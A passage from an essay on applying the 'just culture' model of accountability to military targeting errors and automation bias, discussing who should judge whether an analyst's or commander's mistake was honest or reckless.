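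Many airlines and hospitals use a compromise called "just culture", which protects people who make honest errors but not those who are reckless or conceal errors. At Minab it would probably protect an analyst who trusted the label "naval base". The commanders who bypassed alerts about old data would have to explain themselves, whether or not a school was hit. This fits the experiments in which accountability for accuracy reduced automation errors. Careless rejections and careless approvals would also be equally open to question.

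The difficulty is deciding who should judge whether an error was honest or reckless. In the US military this is normally the commander, who may have approved the strike, demanded the speed that caused the mistake or, like General McKenzie after the Kabul strike, accepted responsibility for the outcome. An outside investigator would have less reason to be lenient. A commander who had just lost soldiers might instead be too severe with an analyst who had rejected a target, so the analyst would need an outside judgement as much as the family of someone killed by mistake would.
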